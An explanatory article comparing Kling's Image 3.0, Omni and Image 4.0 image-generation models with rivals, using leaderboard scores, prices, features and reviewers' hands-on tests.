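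Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, so a leaderboard needs a fixed reference point. Artificial Analysis appears to use the open model FLUX.2 [dev], since it is rated at exactly 1000 points, with no margin of error, on both of the site's image leaderboards.

Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard* combines public votes cast before 1 January 2026 with votes from a panel recruited through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. Kling released its 3.0 models after that date, so all their editing votes must come from the panel.

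Scores from different dates are not comparable. In about June 2026, Artificial Analysis gave GPT Image 2 a rating of 1339 for text-to-image generation. By early autumn its rating was 1171. Its lead over GPT Image 1.5 had only shrunk from 74 points to 66, so most of the drop probably came from a change in the rating scale. But HiDream-O1-Image-1.5, which had been level with GPT Image 1.5, had fallen 85 points behind it. The later voters may have had different tastes, or HiDream's early score may have been based on few votes.

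### Scores for Image 3.0 and Omni

The table combines the editing board, which has 79 entries, with Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which has 165. In the versions used here, the newest models on both boards date from September 2026. Prices are for 1,000 images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

| Model | Released | Generation: score (rank) | Editing: score (rank) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
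| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | Sep 2026 | 1195 (1) | 1181 (1) | $210.70 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Feb 2026 | 1124 (6) | 1108 (8) | $67 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Nov 2025 | 1100 (11) | 1099 (13) | $134 |
| Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro | Jul 2026 | 1088 (14) | 1076 (17) | $40 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | Jul 2026 | 1079 (15) | 1106 (11) | $90 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | Feb 2026 | 1009 (37) | 1057 (23) | $35 |
| Kolors 2.1 | Jul 2025 | 943 (78) | Not listed | $14 |
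| Kling Image 3.0 | Feb 2026 | Not listed | 1000 (45) | $28 |
| Kling Image 3.0 Omni | Feb 2026 | 915 (90) | 956 (58) | $28 |
| Kling Image O1 | Dec 2025 | Not listed | 947 (61) | $28 |

Omni did poorly at generating pictures from text. Its score, based on 4,279 samples, has a margin of error of 7 points either way, which puts it between 87th and 97th. By the Elo formula, voters would prefer its picture to one from Nano Banana 2, released the same month, only 23% of the time.

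More surprisingly, Omni ranked below Kolors 2.1, a Kling model from July 2025 that costs half as much. The 28-point gap is larger than the margins of error, but Omni would still win about 46% of contests between them. Some of Kolors 2.1's votes may also come from the public in 2025, so the comparison isn't perfectly even.

In editing, the standard model, Image 3.0, scored 44 points higher than the fuller Omni model, enough to win 56% of the time. Kling has not explained why. Omni was only 9 points ahead of its predecessor, Image O1, which is effectively a tie because each score has a 9-point margin of error. These results give some support to Kling's claim that Image 3.0 edits better than O1, but almost none to a similar claim for Omni.

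The 3.0 models were not among the leaders when they were new, either. In a spring 2026 version of Artificial Analysis's editing leaderboard, GPT Image 1.5 was first, and the rest of the top five were two Nano Banana models, xAI's grok-imagine-image and Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 Instruct.

Arena, a separate voting site, provides less information about Kling. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports that ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 was the highest-ranked Chinese image model on Arena for 23 to 29 November, in 11th place with 1296 points. Kling's models therefore either ranked lower or were not listed. Arena's scores can't be compared with Artificial Analysis's, because the two sites use different voters and scales.

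### What the votes miss

The features that set Omni apart from Image 3.0 hardly figure in these votes.

Artificial Analysis voters probably never see Omni's 4K output. The site bases its prices on 1K images at each model's default settings, and the test images are probably the same size. Larger images would make little difference on a full-HD monitor, where two images side by side can each be at most 960 pixels wide.

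Each vote compares one picture with another, so a model gets no credit for consistency across a series. In a fairer test, voters would see two complete sets made from the same shot list and judge separately which set kept the people consistent and which told the story better.

The editing test also starts from a single picture, so its score is weak evidence of how well either Kling model handles a harder request, such as one that combines a coat, a street and a saved person.

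Like the AI graders in editing benchmarks, voters can miss small unwanted changes, such as a slightly different face. Their votes also depend on taste, such as whether they like the strong contrast that Overchat noticed.

A model's overall rank can differ from its result in a direct comparison. In Everypixel's test, GPT Image 2 ranked above real photographs overall, but Rebules reports that it had no statistically clear advantage when evaluators compared the two head to head. The article recommends choosing a model by the job it has to do next. That is reasonable advice for Omni, which is best suited to making 4K pictures or storyboards. The votes still count against it for anyone who wants a single picture from a prompt, which is what most people use an image generator for.

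### How the 3.0 models compare with their rivals

Kling's competitors already offered 4K output and linked pictures in February 2026. Google's Nano Banana Pro could produce 4K images and accepted up to 14 reference images, compared with Omni's ten. ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, from December 2025, could produce both 4K pictures and linked sets. Its API allows a total of 15 references and results per request, so a request with three references could return up to 12 pictures. Omni returns up to nine, regardless of how many references the user adds.

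OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 accepted up to 16 input images, but its output images were at most 1,536 pixels on the longer side. Alibaba recommended no more than three input images for the September 2025 version of its Qwen editing model.

Kling compared better on price, at least against the American companies. At 1K, Nano Banana 2 cost more than twice as much as Omni, Nano Banana Pro nearly five times as much and GPT Image 2.5 more than seven times as much. The difference is similar at 4K, where Google launched Nano Banana Pro at 24 cents a picture and Kling charges 5.6 cents.

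By autumn, several cheap models had much better scores. Qwen-Image-3.0 cost $30 per 1,000 pictures, $2 more than Kling, and scored 1076 for generation and 1054 for editing. Meta's Muse Image cost $10 and scored 1112 and 1117. A customer who wanted ordinary single pictures had little reason to choose Omni on price.

A film-maker who needs 200 storyboard frames might still choose it, because they would cost $5.60 at 2K and the saved elements would also work in Kling's video models. Whether that is good value depends on how many frames the film-maker has to throw away, and no leaderboard measures that.

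### Kling Image 4.0

Kuaishou launched Kling Image 4.0 on the evening of 17 November 2026. It had its own launch, whereas the February image models had been an addition to a video launch. Developers could use Image 4.0 through the API from the start, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou launches Kling Image 4.0 with native 8K generation* (2026).

陈 explains the new interest in images as a response to trouble in video. By one outside estimate of daily computing use, ByteDance's Seedance had more than 80% of the text-to-video market in May, and Kling had about 14%. Images cost less to generate and have many commercial uses. Many videos also start from images, so a customer who makes characters and storyboards with another company may stay there for the video. This account of Kling's motives is plausible, but Kuaishou does not report image revenue separately, and the size of the opportunity is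 unclear.

The main changes since Omni are:

| | Image 3.0 Omni | Image 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest output | 4K | 8K |
| Linked pictures per request | 2 to 9 | Up to 10 |
| Prompt | Up to 2,500 characters | Up to 15,000 tokens |
| Text in one picture | No published limit | Up to 2,000 characters |
| Fonts | Described in the prompt | More than 70 presets, or a reference picture |
| Design, according to Kling | Diffusion transformer | Unified autoregressive model |

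If Kling names 8K the way it names its smaller sizes, a square 8K picture has 8,192 pixels on each side and four times as many pixels in total as a 4K one. Printed at 300 pixels per inch, it would be about 27 inches wide instead of 14. Kling calls the 8K output native, and that claim needs the same caution as it did for 4K.

The change of design may matter more. A diffusion model starts with noise and refines the whole picture at once. An autoregressive model works more like a language model, producing a sequence of tokens in which each depends on the prompt and on all the tokens before it. If the picture's tokens are *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and *c* is the prompt with its references, the model learns

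*p*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ | *c*) = *p*(*x*₁ | *c*) × *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁, *c*) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁, *c*)

A single transformer can process the instructions and reference pictures and generate the result in one sequence. Zhidongxi's *首发实测Kling Image 4.0* (2026), a hands-on review from a Chinese technology site, contrasts this design with systems that attach a language model to a separate diffusion model. For a linked set, the transformer could first plan all ten pictures, then refer back to the earlier ones as it generates each new one.

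This design can be slow. If each token covers 16 by 16 pixels, an 8K square image has 262,144 tokens, far too many to generate quickly one at a time. Kling may use larger tokens, generate many at once or leave fine detail to a later stage, but Kling AI describes the framework only in general terms in its launch post.

### Is Image 4.0 really sixth?

Kling says Image 4.0 ranks sixth on the Artificial Analysis board. *可灵AI发布全新Kling Image 4.0，AA榜单排名超越Nano Banana* (杨, 2026) reported the ranking the morning after the launch. *Kling launches Image 4.0 with native 8K generation* (Laguilles, 2026) repeated it on 3 December and added that the model was ahead of Nano Banana 2.1 and Muse Image. Both articles rely on Kling for the ranking.

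The company's English press release, *Kling AI Launches Kling Image 4.0 with Photographic Realism* (Media OutReach Newswire, 2026), is vaguer. It claims "a leading position" in generation and editing without giving an overall rank, though it does report third place for designing user interfaces. It also refers to the model as "Kling Image 4.0 Preview", so the version that people voted on may differ from the one on sale.

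Kling's claim of sixth place can't be checked against the autumn versions of the two boards, because neither includes Image 4.0 or Nano Banana 2.1. But they do show how big an improvement the claim implies. Muse Image had 1112 points for generation, so a model ahead of it would be about 200 points above Omni and would beat Omni roughly three times in four. Sixth place is possible, since rivals have also improved quickly. For example, Seedream 5.0 Pro was 70 points above Seedream 5.0 Lite, released five months earlier. It is also unclear whether Kling's claim refers to generation, editing or both.

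### First tests of Image 4.0

陈 gave Image 4.0 and Seedream 5.5 the same detailed prompt, for an astronaut drinking from a water pouch inside a space station.

| Instruction | Kling Image 4.0 | Seedream 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks from a pouch in her right hand | Correct hand, unnatural pose | Correct hand, more natural pose |
| Chinese flag on her left arm | On the right arm | Correct |
| Strong side light on her face | Correct | Missing |
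| Round window | Correct | Oval |
| Three floating drops of water | Too many | Too many |
| Golden glow around the edge of the Earth | Missing | Missing |

Kling also put the helmet's visor in the wrong place and made it look like plastic. The face it generated looked more artificial than Seedream's. 陈 judged Seedream slightly better, which seems fair, but the test used only one prompt, and another might have reversed the result.

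Zhidongxi tried a wider range of tasks. In an 8K portrait of a woman, her hair and the texture of her leather jacket stayed clear in close-up crops, but the reviewer found small flaws in how realistic she and her surroundings looked. When asked to change a video-game character's clothes and weapon, the model made both changes but left rough details and altered more than it should have. A magazine poster with about 400 Chinese characters of body text had a clear layout, but tests with dense text produced some wrong characters, so text within the 2,000-character limit can still contain errors.

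Zhidongxi and Leiphone also tested linked sets of images. Zhidongxi asked for ten frames about a young woman waiting alone for the last underground train. When it arrives, she sees herself, ten years older, in the carriage. The young woman's clothes and general appearance stayed fairly consistent. Leiphone supplied a still from the film *Portrait of a Lady on Fire* and a short story about two women burning an unsent letter. The model ordered the long shots and close-ups sensibly, but the faces still changed slightly between frames and some movements didn't connect.

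Leiphone's other main test was to make a sales page for a 5-yuan baked sweet potato in the style of an Apple product launch. The model invented a brand, a slogan and several pages of material from one photograph and a one-sentence prompt. It also made up where the potato was grown, so a shop that published the page unchecked could be making false claims about its product.

### What the new model suggests about 3.0

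Kling chose which improvements to advertise, so they are only indirect evidence about the older models. The evidence is strongest for text. Overchat found spelling mistakes in February, and Leiphone reports that users of 3.0 could describe a font in the prompt but had limited control over the result. With 4.0, they can select words in a picture and change them. When Leiphone tried this on a poster, the rest of the design stayed the same.

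Other companies had this problem too. Leiphone cites BizGenEval, a Microsoft Research test from March 2026 that uses 400 prompts and 8,000 questions to check the results. BizGenEval found that leading models made attractive posters but struggled with exact layouts and with giving each object the right properties.

In Omni's Image Series Mode, nine shots had to share 2,500 characters, including the description of the cast. Image 4.0 eases this limit by allowing up to 1,500 tokens for each of ten shots, enough for several paragraphs. The number of pictures rose by only one, so Kling seems to have put more effort into planning and consistency than into longer sets.

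There is less reason to think that 4K limited users, since few jobs need more and reviewers of the 3.0 models complained about text, not resolution. 8K may be useful for large displays, but it also lets Kling advertise a higher resolution than Seedream 5.5, which has a 4K maximum.

The 3.0 models are probably still available. Kling's launch post for Image 4.0 does not mention withdrawing them, and the menu on that page still links to the user guides for Image 3.0 and Omni. LLM Stats' *Kling v3 Omni Image* also lists Omni at 2.8 cents per picture through both Replicate and fal. The listing labels the licence non-commercial, but Kling allows commercial use on its paid plans, so a business should check the terms of whichever service it uses.
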